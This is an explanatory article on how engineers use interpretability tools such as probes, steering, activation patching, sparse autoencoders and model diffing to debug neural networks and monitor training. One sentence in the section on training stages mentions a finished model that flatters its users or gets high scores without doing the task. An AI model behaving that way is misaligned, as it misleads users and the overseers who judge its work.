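# How Engineers Use Interpretability Tools to Build and Debug Neural Networks

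## What engineers can see inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers developed its tools mostly to find out how networks work, but engineers also use them for tasks such as checking that a training run is healthy, looking for the cause of a wrong answer, or testing a model before its release. These tools are white-box methods, which read or change the numbers inside the model. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. A company's own engineers have the access that white-box methods need, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights, but a customer who uses a model through a web service usually sees only text.

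The first modern tools were for images. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters inside AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that researchers then moved to language, at first inspecting single neurons by hand, and by mid-2024 had tools that extract features from models with billions of weights. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long sought a full explanation of how networks work, but now gives more of its effort to research that could help safety work within 18 months.

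### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list on. The multipliers, called weights, stay fixed while the model runs, and downloading a model means downloading a file of its weights. The list a layer produces for a given input is an activation, so activations change with the input. A neuron is a single position in that list.

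Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token gets its own activation at every layer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. The activation after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting list plus everything the first 20 layers added. Some of the additions come from attention, which moves information from one token to another, and the rest come from small blocks that work on each token separately. An engineer who changes this sum at layer 20 also changes what every later layer receives.

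Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's output was. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. From the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

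Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. All the stages change the same weights, and the weight file contains no record of which stage caused a finished model to flatter its users or to get high scores without doing the task.

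### Why a faulty network is hard to debug

An engineer who has a neural network's weights can print any number in its calculation. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released with its weights, has about eight billion weights and 32 layers, and each layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 131 million numbers, not counting the values computed within each layer. These numbers have no descriptive names. Someone reading an ordinary program can guess what a variable called `retry_count` holds, but if position 2,310 in layer 17 holds 0.83, no documentation explains what that value measures.

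Early researchers hoped to find a separate neuron for each concept, such as cats or chairs, but mostly did not. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. With 4,096 neurons, there are more than eight million such pairs. But this code works only when few concepts are active at once. If cat and chair are both present, all three neurons fire, which is also the pattern for cat and bread.

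This is why most of the tools look for directions rather than neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, with a set proportion for each position. The more of the pattern an activation contains, the more strongly the network is thought to encode the matching property. Engineers call this property a feature, and they call the way activations encode it the network's internal representation of the feature. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation. It holds in many cases, but some concepts lie along curved surfaces among the activations, and a single direction misses part of them. Some researchers still study individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the running total at the same time, and that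 they are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed.

The missing labels matter more because faults in a neural network are often hard to notice. A mistake in ordinary code often stops the program, but Andrej Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) warns that a network with a wrong learning rate, or with inputs scaled differently from those it was first trained on, will most of the time "train but silently work a bit worse". Training adjusts the other weights to compensate for the fault, so the loss still falls, and the engineer has no fault-free version of the run to compare it with. In *Comgra*, Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues (2024) describe a bug of this kind in their own network. It slowed training but still let the network learn, and they think it very unlikely that they would have noticed it without the inspection tool they were building.

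Testing a model's outputs does not show how it produced them. Two models can give the same answers on a test set even though one uses a general method and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work for those questions. The difference appears only when the inputs change, which may be after the models are released.

### The tools, by what goes in and what comes out

Training telemetry is the simplest way to see inside a network. The engineer chooses some quantities, such as the size of the gradient in each layer, and the training program records them at intervals, producing curves over time. Dietz and colleagues recommend recording how much an activation varies across the examples in a batch. If the variation shrinks, the network may be starting to treat all its inputs alike. If it keeps growing, something is steadily pushing the values further apart, and the network may still solve its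 task, but less efficiently than it could. The engineer has to choose the quantities before training starts. Getting one that wasn't logged means running the training again, which may cost too much to be practical on a large model.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from one layer, each labeled for some property of the input, such as whether the text is a complaint. Given a new activation, the trained probe returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a coefficient, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. Probing does not change the model.

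Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The engineer supplies a direction *v* and a strength α, and the software replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. The model still produces its ordinary kind of output, but the content changes if the direction affects it. Engineers often compute the direction from the same labelled activations they would use for a probe, by subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. The weights do not change, so switching off the addition restores the original model.

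In activation patching, an engineer runs a model on two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and another asking for the capital of Italy. The engineer saves an activation from the Italy run, copies it into the same place in the France run, and lets the model finish its calculation. The engineer then measures how far the answer moved from Paris towards Rome. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where a change alters the answer.

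A probe requires the engineer to know in advance which property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* of nearly all zeros, in which each non-zero entry gives the strength of one feature. It then reconstructs the activation by multiplying each entry by that feature's direction and adding the results, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the table of directions. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty relies on the assumption described above that only a few concepts are active at once. The features have no names, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which each feature is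 strongest and writes a description. Later work has cast doubt on several steps, including this one.

Model diffing compares two models, typically the same model before and after fine-tuning, by running the same set of prompts through both. It lists the internal features that have appeared, grown stronger or changed role. Engineers can use it to investigate what a round of training changed without first guessing which behaviour to test.

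Training data attribution ranks training examples by how much each contributed to something the model did. One family of methods searches the training text for word-for-word matches with the output. Another uses gradients to estimate how the model's behaviour would have changed if a given example had counted for slightly more in training. Barez and colleagues point out that neither needs to look at activations. Engineers combine attribution with tools that do examine the model's internals, using the internals to guess where a behaviour came from and the training data to check that guess.

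An activation verbaliser takes an activation and returns a passage of ordinary text. It is hard to train because nobody has a correct translation to compare its output with. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into text, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This reward does not require the text to be true. The descriptions grew more informative during training in the paper's tests, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, cautions that they sometimes contain invented details. One described a phrase about a white jacket that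 was not in the input. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

### A worked example: one direction, a probe and a steering step

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic of a probe is the same with two. Suppose an engineer wants to detect complaints among customers' messages. Over a set of labelled messages the average activation is (3, 1) for complaints and (1, 1) for everything else. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction:

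(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The engineer scores an activation by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. The average activation for complaints scores 2×3 + 0×1 = 6, and the average for other messages scores 2. The point midway between the two averages, (2, 1), scores 4, which the engineer uses as the threshold.

A new message arrives with the activation (2.5, 4). Its score is 2×2.5 + 0×4 = 5, which is above the threshold of 4, so the probe classifies the message as a complaint. The second entry is 4, while both groups average 1, which suggests that this message is unlike the ones in the training set. That difference doesn't affect the score because the probe's direction has a zero in that position.

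Now the engineer steers, subtracting half the direction:

(2.5, 4) − ½ × (2, 0) = (1.5, 4)

The new activation scores 3, below the threshold, and the probe no longer reports a complaint.

The probe and the steering step use the same direction, so subtracting α times (2, 0) lowers the score by 4α in any network, even one whose later layers ignore the first entry. The lower score therefore does not show that the model has stopped treating the message as a complaint. To find out whether behaviour changes, the engineer has to run the remaining layers from (1.5, 4) and compare the reply with the one the model would have given without the subtraction.

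### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that someone can recover a property from a model's activations, so the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its output, which is a stronger claim. This distinction applies to all work with a model's internals.

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. The probe may have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property. For example, word frequency is correlated with part of speech, so a probe for nouns may partly be a probe for rare words. The information may also be left over from an earlier step and unused by later ones. Or, if the probe is itself a sizeable network, it may compute a property that the model never represented in any convenient form.

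A probe can score well by memorising its labels instead of detecting information in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe reached 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 on the random ones, most of its success would come from its capacity to memorise. The check can strengthen the evidence that the network contains the information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

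To learn whether the model uses the information, the engineer must intervene and watch the output. One way is to erase the information by removing everything in an activation that lies along the probe's direction. In the example above, this turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). If the model now answers complaints worse, the erased part was probably contributing. But erasure can also damage other information that shares the direction. Here the new first entry of 0 is lower than the average of 1 for ordinary messages, so the result lies to one side of both groups instead of resembling a typical non-complaint. Unchanged replies are also hard to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and the model may be getting it from somewhere else.

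Engineers can test the converse, whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, by copying it into another input's activation. For example, an engineer can take an ordinary message with the activation (1.2, 0.5), replace the first entry with the 2.5 from the complaint, and let the model continue from (2.5, 0.5). If the model starts to apologise, the copied entry contained information that later layers use.

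A feature can be active in a real model without affecting its answer. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), asked a model for the colour of grass and examined the active features using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers. Two features looked alike by every usual sign. Both fired on the same token of the question, both had fired most strongly elsewhere on passages about green, and both raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature's connections explained why. It fed into later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character strings that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer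 from the code for green to the code for blue. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore depend on the question, so a finding about use applies to the particular prompts tested.

They then tested whether a language model could predict which feature in a group of look-alikes would affect the answer to a given prompt. Each of the ten groups had only one such feature, and the model ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. When the model saw only the passages on which each feature fired most strongly, the usual basis for naming a feature, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, and the team presents these updates as preliminary, but the result is a reason not to assume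 that a feature's description states what the feature does.

Even a successful intervention is limited evidence of how a model normally works. If intervening along a direction reliably changes the model's replies, that direction has a causal influence on them. But the intervention may also disturb several features at once, or push the model into a state that no real input would produce and get the desired reply through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

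Whether an engineer needs to show that a model uses a piece of information, and not just that the information is present, depends on the task. A filter that flags messages for human review can rely on information in the model whether or not the model uses it, as long as that information is still present when the filter runs on real traffic. Fixing a fault requires knowing what the model uses, because editing a feature it doesn't use leaves the fault in place.

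## Terms borrowed from software debugging and how well they fit

Engineers who debug neural networks borrow much of their vocabulary from programming. They set breakpoints, log values, diff two versions of a model and patch the result. These terms are useful for deciding what to do next, but they rest on assumptions about programs that may not hold for a network. For instance, a programmer who patches a function can usually find what else in the program calls it.

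The idea that weights are code is usually credited to Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction, but with a neural network, the programmer supplies an architecture and a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples, and training searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy therefore treats the data and the architecture as the source code, training as the compiler, and the weights as the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces. When the network fails on rare cases, the programmer adds labelled examples of them instead of writing code. For this reason, he asked for programming tools that work on datasets, such as an editor that brings up images whose high loss suggests a wrong label.

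"Compiler" is the borrowed term that fits least well. A compiler preserves the meaning of the source code and, with the right settings, records which line each instruction came from. Training keeps no such record, and each batch of examples shifts a great many weights a little, so no weight comes from one particular example. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), a paper about a visual debugging tool, contrasts this with traditional debugging and says there is often "no definite connection between an error and its source". The paper's definition of debugging covers errors in a model's architecture, behaviour and training data. If a model misreads blurred photographs, for example, either more blurred examples or a different architecture might fix the problem.

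### Debuggers, breakpoints and logs

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, read or change its variables, and continue. The nearest equivalent in a network is a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the network finishes its calculation. In PyTorch, the library engineers use to write many language models, the hook receives that part's input and output. It can save the output or replace it, in which case the later layers use the replacement. A hook is therefore enough for activation patching and steering. It doesn't pause the model by itself, though an engineer can put an ordinary breakpoint inside it. PyTorch also has a hook that attaches to every part of a network at once, but it is only for debugging and profiling, according to the reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*.

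Hooks reach fewer places than breakpoints do. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a standard hook can access only the inputs and outputs of a module, a named block of the network, and not the values computed inside it. Hooks can access even less in software built for speed. Fast methods such as FlashAttention merge the steps that produce and use attention scores, which set how much information each token takes from the others, so hooks can't read those scores.

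Recording a value can also change the model's output. Yu and colleagues built a tool that copies values from almost any point in a model, and tested it on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Recording at most points left the output identical to the last bit. Recording the queries and keys, from which the model computes its attention scores, changed the output slightly when the model ran on 16-bit numbers. The copying had stopped the software from merging neighbouring steps, and running those steps separately can add an extra rounding. The difference disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Programmers have a similar problem when a debugger slows a program enough to hide a timing fault.

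*Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) compares watching only the loss during training to debugging software without seeing its internal state. The loss shows that a run is going badly but not why. In the paper's example, two runs have nearly identical loss curves, but one takes steps so large that the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss, while the other takes steps so small that the weights barely move. The first run needs a lower learning rate and the second a higher one, but an engineer can't tell from the loss curves which is which.

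Schneider and colleagues note that an ordinary debugger would show every weight in a neural network and every pixel in the training images, but that this rarely helps anyone train a network successfully. A single weight seldom explains a failure the way one wrong variable can in an ordinary program. Their tool reports statistics instead, such as how the gradients vary across a batch.

Part of the reason is that a transformer's internal values have no names. In *Transformers for software engineers* (Made of Bugs), a software engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team describes a transformer's running total as an "opaque data structure" that supports two operations: querying it with a direction, as a probe does, and updating it by adding a direction, as steering does. A programmer at a breakpoint can look up `retry_count` by name, but an engineer inspecting a transformer first has to find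 a direction worth querying.

Debuggers also narrow a search by showing which code ran. When a program crashes, the debugger lists the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and the programmer can usually ignore code that never ran. *Software 2.0* lists as an advantage that neural networks do the same amount of calculation on every input, without the branching of ordinary code. This is a drawback for debugging, because nearly every weight in a typical network took part in producing the wrong answer. The search is a little narrower in models that send each token through only some of their blocks.

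Logging carries over better, because training telemetry is itself a log of chosen measurements. A programmer who left something out of the log can often add a line and rerun the failing request in seconds, but repeating a large training run may not be feasible. Recording everything creates another problem, because Dietz and colleagues found that too many recordings make it easy to lose track of how the values depend on one another. Their tool, Comgra, can record often at the start of training and less often later, and it sets the rate separately for each kind of input so that rare kinds still appear. An engineer who finds an extreme value in the log can work backwards through the calculation to the earliest point where that example differs sharply from the rest of its batch. Programmers trace an error back through function calls in much the same way, although an unusual value in a network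 isn't necessarily wrong.

### Decompiling

Someone who has a program's binary but not its source code can try to decompile it, turning the machine instructions back into readable code. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its work on transformers in these terms. A 2022 essay by Chris Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, develops the comparison in detail. Olah compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable.

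Olah argues that nobody can learn what a model does by trying every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens. Reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs and solve it by reading the code, which has a fixed length however many inputs the program accepts. A model's weights are also a description of fixed length, but understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations it connects represent, just as understanding the line `y = x + 5` requires knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. Olah concludes that splitting activations into parts that people can understand separately is arguably the central task of the field.

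A program's memory is often easy to split into meaningful parts because processors work on bytes, which encourages a layout where each byte holds one thing. Olah sees something similar inside a network's layers, where the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, making a feature more likely to get its own neuron. The comparison fails for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

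The match is worse for the running total that passes between a transformer's layers, because the total is a list of numbers whose positions have no special status. For example, if the total is (3, 1), a later layer might read it by taking its dot product with (1, 0), which gives 3. If both lists are rotated by 90 degrees, the total becomes (−1, 3) and the layer takes its dot product with (0, 1), which still gives 3. Elhage and colleagues point out that an engineer could apply such a rotation to all the weights that interact with the total without changing the model's behaviour, even though the first position would then hold −1 instead of 3.

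Elhage and colleagues decompiled some very small transformers, which had at most two layers and used only attention, without the blocks that process each token separately. They turned the weights of one-layer models into readable tables that show how an earlier token and the current one together change the probability of each possible next token. In two-layer models, they found pairs of attention steps that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers and includes both kinds of block. The researchers call their lack of progress on the omitted blocks a major weakness and say that fully reverse engineering models like GPT-3 is "a very long way" off.

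Karpathy and Olah also mean different things by source code. In *Software 2.0*, it is the data and the architecture, which the developer still has. Elhage and Olah use it to mean a readable algorithm that nobody wrote, which they hope to recover. Someone decompiling an ordinary program usually knows that a readable version once existed. Engineers have no such assurance with a large network, and the shortest accurate description of some of its behaviour may be too long for anyone to read.

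### Diffs, patches and unit tests

A diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the appeal of applying the idea to models by pointing out that no programmer would audit a million lines to approve an update when a tool can show the 50 that changed. The phrase "model diffing" is older. According to the GreaterWrong forum page *Model Diffing*, it first appeared in a post about Olah's views on AI safety, and Anthropic's interpretability team later popularised it.

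A text diff is exact, so a programmer can rely on every unlisted line being unchanged. Comparing two weight files number by number would also be exact, but would produce a long list of unnamed numbers. Model diffing compares features instead, and its list of features is an estimate. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind Anthropic's article, tested their method on artificial data in which they had planted differences. It found more of them than earlier methods did, but generally raised more false alarms. Anthropic warns that on real models a single comparison can flag thousands of features, of which perhaps only a few matter. The method also doesn't show whether a difference came from a deliberate choice by the developer or from an accident of the training data, whereas the records programmers keep with their code normally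 include who made each change and why.

A patch is a small change to a program that corrects a fault. Before releasing one, a programmer can find the functions that call the changed code, rerun their tests, and expect unconnected code to behave as before. In a network, a steering direction or an edit to the weights corresponds to a patch. Activation patching, despite its name, helps the engineer locate a cause but doesn't repair the network, because the copied activation lasts for only one run.

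Networks have dependencies too, but listing them rules out very little, because every layer of a transformer reads the running total to which all earlier layers have added their output. Elhage and colleagues show how to calculate the direct connection between any two layers by multiplying the weights with which one writes to the total by the weights with which the other reads from it. A model with 96 layers has 4,560 such pairs. Dietz and colleagues accordingly describe the effects of switching off part of a network as hard to predict, and their tool displays the altered run and the normal one for comparison. *Software 2.0* presents the merging of parts as a benefit, because a programmer can join two separately trained networks and train them further as one, so that each adapts to the other. This training also makes the two networks less separate, so a patch to one is harder to confine to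 it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, rank "surgical" fixes among the most useful things interpretability could offer, because retraining is expensive and can cause new faults. They concede that such fixes are "not yet fully practical". They also want researchers to check on standard benchmarks that a fix leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged. These checks are a sensible substitute for tracing dependencies, but they can miss changes in behaviours that the benchmarks don't cover.

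"Unit test" is probably the term that fits worst. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, a sorting function given 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. Engineers can test the code that runs a network this way, and *Software 2.0* argues that correctness is easier to guarantee for this code than for ordinary software because it consists mostly of a few operations such as matrix multiplication. These tests check the arithmetic but not the weights, and for most learned layers nobody can write down the correct output.

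Dietz and colleagues come closest to unit testing when they advise engineers to record a few toy examples and check whether every activation is as expected. This works when the engineer knows what the intermediate values should be. The example task in their tutorial involves partial sums, which they calculate separately and store in the tool alongside the network's own values. No one could calculate such values for a trait like politeness. Tests of a finished language model usually run the whole model and grade its reply, which programmers would call end-to-end testing. Anthropic observes that the people who write these evaluations can cover only risks they have already thought of. Unit tests have the same weakness, but programmers can measure which lines of code their tests have run. Any single test of a typical network uses nearly all the weights, so the same measure would always be close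 to 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

### What counts as a bug

A bug is a departure from what a program is supposed to do, so the word implies that there is a specification. Schneider and colleagues sort deep learning bugs into three types. Implementation bugs are ordinary mistakes in the code. Training bugs make training inefficient or unsuccessful, as when an engineer forgets to rescale the input images. Prediction bugs are a trained model's wrong answers on particular examples. Few would dispute that code should run, that training should make progress, or that a model is wrong if it labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. The term is harder to apply to behaviour that the training objective doesn't specify.

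The loss measures outputs on the training examples. It doesn't specify how the model should arrive at those outputs, or what it should do with other kinds of input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with translation into Spanish. The sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" gives no gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes *el doctor*. The translation is valid, but the model may have used the masculine as the default form, or it may have learned from its data that doctors are men.

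They then imagine a training set in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One model could learn to use the masculine for doctors and another to use it for men. Both would give the same outputs on every training example and so have the same loss. Their outputs would differ for a female doctor or a male nurse, neither of whom appears in the data. Neither model violates its training objective, so calling the first one faulty relies on a further requirement, that profession should not decide gender. That may be a very good requirement, and the law imposes something like it for some decisions, but it was not part of the training objective.

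Specifications for ordinary software also have gaps, and programmers often discover a requirement only when a user complains. A colleague can still find and read the code that the programmer wrote to fill each gap. When a neural network is trained, the gaps are filled by whatever rule happens to lower the loss, and that rule is not written down anywhere.

A known shortcut in the data doesn't prove that the model has a bug. Lee and colleagues describe the history of a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers discovered that in popular datasets a model could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, so they rebuilt the datasets and devised training methods to remove the shortcut. Later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the shortcut, even when the data made it available, a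 fact that accuracy on the original test could not have shown.

### Features that do not behave like components

Debugging also depends on a program's parts having stable, separate functions. A function that calculates sales tax does so every time it runs, so fixing it corrects the tax on every invoice. Lee and colleagues argue that many features engineers find in networks are not like this, and they give three conditions under which the debugging analogy "collapses". A feature may affect several behaviours, so changing it to fix one disturbs the others. An intervention may work on some inputs but fail on similar ones. Or several features may seem to explain the same behaviour equally well, with no principled way to decide which one causes it. In these cases, the engineer has found something closer to a correlation than to a distinct part with its own function.

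They have evidence that this happens. In steering work they cite, the effect of adding a direction varied widely from one input to another. In another case, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. The two similar features for green in the colour-of-grass experiment were a mild case of competing explanations, because suppressing each in turn showed which one affected the answer. Competing explanations are harder to separate when suppressing either feature changes the answer.

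Programs have all these kinds of faults. Many functions may share a variable, a timing error may appear in one run in a thousand, and an error report may fit several causes. Programmers can usually narrow the explanations to one by reading the code, but engineers have no equivalent text to read for a neural network. Lee and colleagues therefore want a debugging claim to name a stable cause, predict what an intervention will do, and state in advance what would count as failure, so that a test could prove the claim wrong.

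Some networks come closer to this because their designers built in named parts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, then bases its answer on them. Lee and colleagues cite one that assessed knee X-rays for osteoarthritis and performed significantly better when experts corrected its predictions. However, experts have to choose and label the concepts, which may not transfer to another task or even another dataset.

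The best reply to these objections is that people routinely debug large software systems they only partly understand. Olah notes that a compiled operating system is also enormous, and that people often manage to understand such programs eventually. Most repairs don't require understanding the whole program. Anthropic's programmer approves an update after reading 50 lines, and Orgad and colleagues argue that partial insight into a model can rule out hypotheses. For example, if a support model ignores a customer's complaint but a reliable probe detects the complaint in a late layer, the engineer can stop looking for a fault that lost the information before that layer.

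Debugging doesn't require complete understanding, but partial understanding is especially useful in software because programs have boundaries between their parts. A programmer who has never read the code that stores files can rely on its documented behaviour, and can usually tell when it behaves differently. The unexamined parts of a network have no documentation, so an engineer can't assume that they are irrelevant to a repair. Partial knowledge of the internals can still narrow the search for a fault and suggest what to change, but the engineer has to test the whole model again to find out whether the change did any damage elsewhere.

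## Using internal measurements to run training and choose architectures

Training is the first stage at which engineers can use a network's internals, and mistakes at this stage waste the most computing time. Training a large language model typically occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Engineers therefore monitor the network's measurements during training and look for abnormal values. They trace these to the code, the settings or the data, make a change, and check whether the measurements return to normal.

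### What to log and what counts as an anomaly

The simplest logs cover the network as a whole. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 language models, describes a dashboard that logs the loss, gradient size, number of invalid values and hardware use every 500 steps. The dashboard never changes the run itself, but the developers investigate by hand when the gradient jumps or the loss is no longer a number.

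Larger runs log similar quantities for each layer and component, and the volume of data soon becomes a problem. The company StepFun reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that training its model on 4,096 processors produced nearly six million measurement messages per step. Combining them inside the training loop would have roughly doubled the time per step, so the processors sent them to a separate server, which reduced the added time to about a tenth of a second. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a log with less overhead, in which engineers measure only the last part of a batch, collect the results in a table with an entry for each layer, and use the highest and lowest values for alerts.

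Many of these measurements concern a design called a mixture of experts, which many recent large models use. Each layer has many small blocks, called experts, instead of one big block. A router, which is a small set of learned weights, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

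If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others get little training. Uneven routing also wastes time when the experts sit on different processors, because the rest of the group has to wait for the busiest processor (*Function Over Form*, 2026). Developers commonly add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven routing. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, while a weak one leaves the routing uneven.

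The same paper introduced a measure of imbalance called MaxVio, short for maximal violation. For one layer,

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

where an expert's load is the number of tokens it receives. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each of 1,000 tokens to one of them, with loads of 700, 100, 100 and 100. The average load is 250, so MaxVio is (700 − 250) / 250 = 1.8. A perfectly balanced layer scores 0, and the highest possible score here is 3, when one expert receives everything. With *N* experts in a layer and *k* chosen for each token, the maximum is *N*/*k* − 1, so the same score can be moderate in one model and extreme in another.

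MaxVio depends only on the busiest expert. Loads of 700, 300, 0 and 0 also give 1.8, even though two experts receive no tokens. *Motif 3* detects that case with a separate measurement, the ratio of the smallest load to the median load. StepFun found that token counts can also miss a dead expert, because an expert's output could shrink to almost nothing while the router still sent it tokens as usual. *Step 3.5 Flash* therefore recommends logging the size of each expert's activations and weights as well.

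Few of these measurements have a fixed normal value. As a rule of thumb, *Motif 3* suggests worrying when the largest activation is more than about ten times the typical size. More often, engineers compare a layer with its neighbours, an expert with the median expert, or a run with an earlier one. Such comparisons can still mislead if the measurement is the wrong one. For example, some teams track how similar a router's weights are for different experts, since growing similarity might mean the experts are becoming redundant. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of zero in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet one router spread its probabilities across the experts as evenly as the other. Adding the same numbers to every expert's router weights can raise the similarity without changing any routing decisions.

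In StepFun's run, the training loss barely moved while one or two experts in the deepest layers began to produce far larger outputs than the others, enough to risk numerical overflow. The team tried two remedies, which had indistinguishable loss curves but differed in the ratio of the largest expert output to the median one. Limiting the weights only delayed the ratio's growth, whereas limiting the activations inside the experts stopped it. The comparison shows that the second remedy removes the anomaly, but because the loss was the same in every case, it doesn't show how much damage the anomaly would have done.

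Internal measurements can also reveal a problem before the loss or the gradient size does. Huang and colleagues deliberately reduced the precision of part of the attention calculation in a model with eight billion weights. In one run, their measure of the weight updates diverged from its value in a normal run about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient size were still falling. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. After the researchers introduced a distortion, the mismatch between the two programs became noticeable before the gradient looked unusual. In both experiments, the researchers had planted the fault and knew roughly where to look. An engineer watching thousands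 of curves for an unknown fault has a harder job and should expect false alarms.

### Tracing an anomaly to its cause

The most convincing way to trace a fault is to replace one suspected component at a time and rerun the training. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, did this for a fault that had gone unexplained for more than two years. When people trained GPT-2, a small older language model, using 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention, the loss would explode after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the training batches in a failed run and replayed it every time, so that only their changes could alter the result.

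Measurements of the weights showed an abnormal spike in the attention part of layer 2. Training still failed when only layer 2 used FlashAttention, and succeeded when every layer except layer 2 used it. Further swaps narrowed the fault to one intermediate value in the gradient calculation, and then to rounding in the attention output used to compute that value. Each layer of this model runs attention in 12 parallel units called heads. Calculating the output more precisely for just six heads prevented the failure.

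Rounding errors are usually harmless because positive and negative errors cancel out. In this case, the errors were biased in one direction, and the activations involved were similar across tokens and training steps, so each error pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as the last. Qiu and Yao made a small change that removed the rounding bias, and training became stable.

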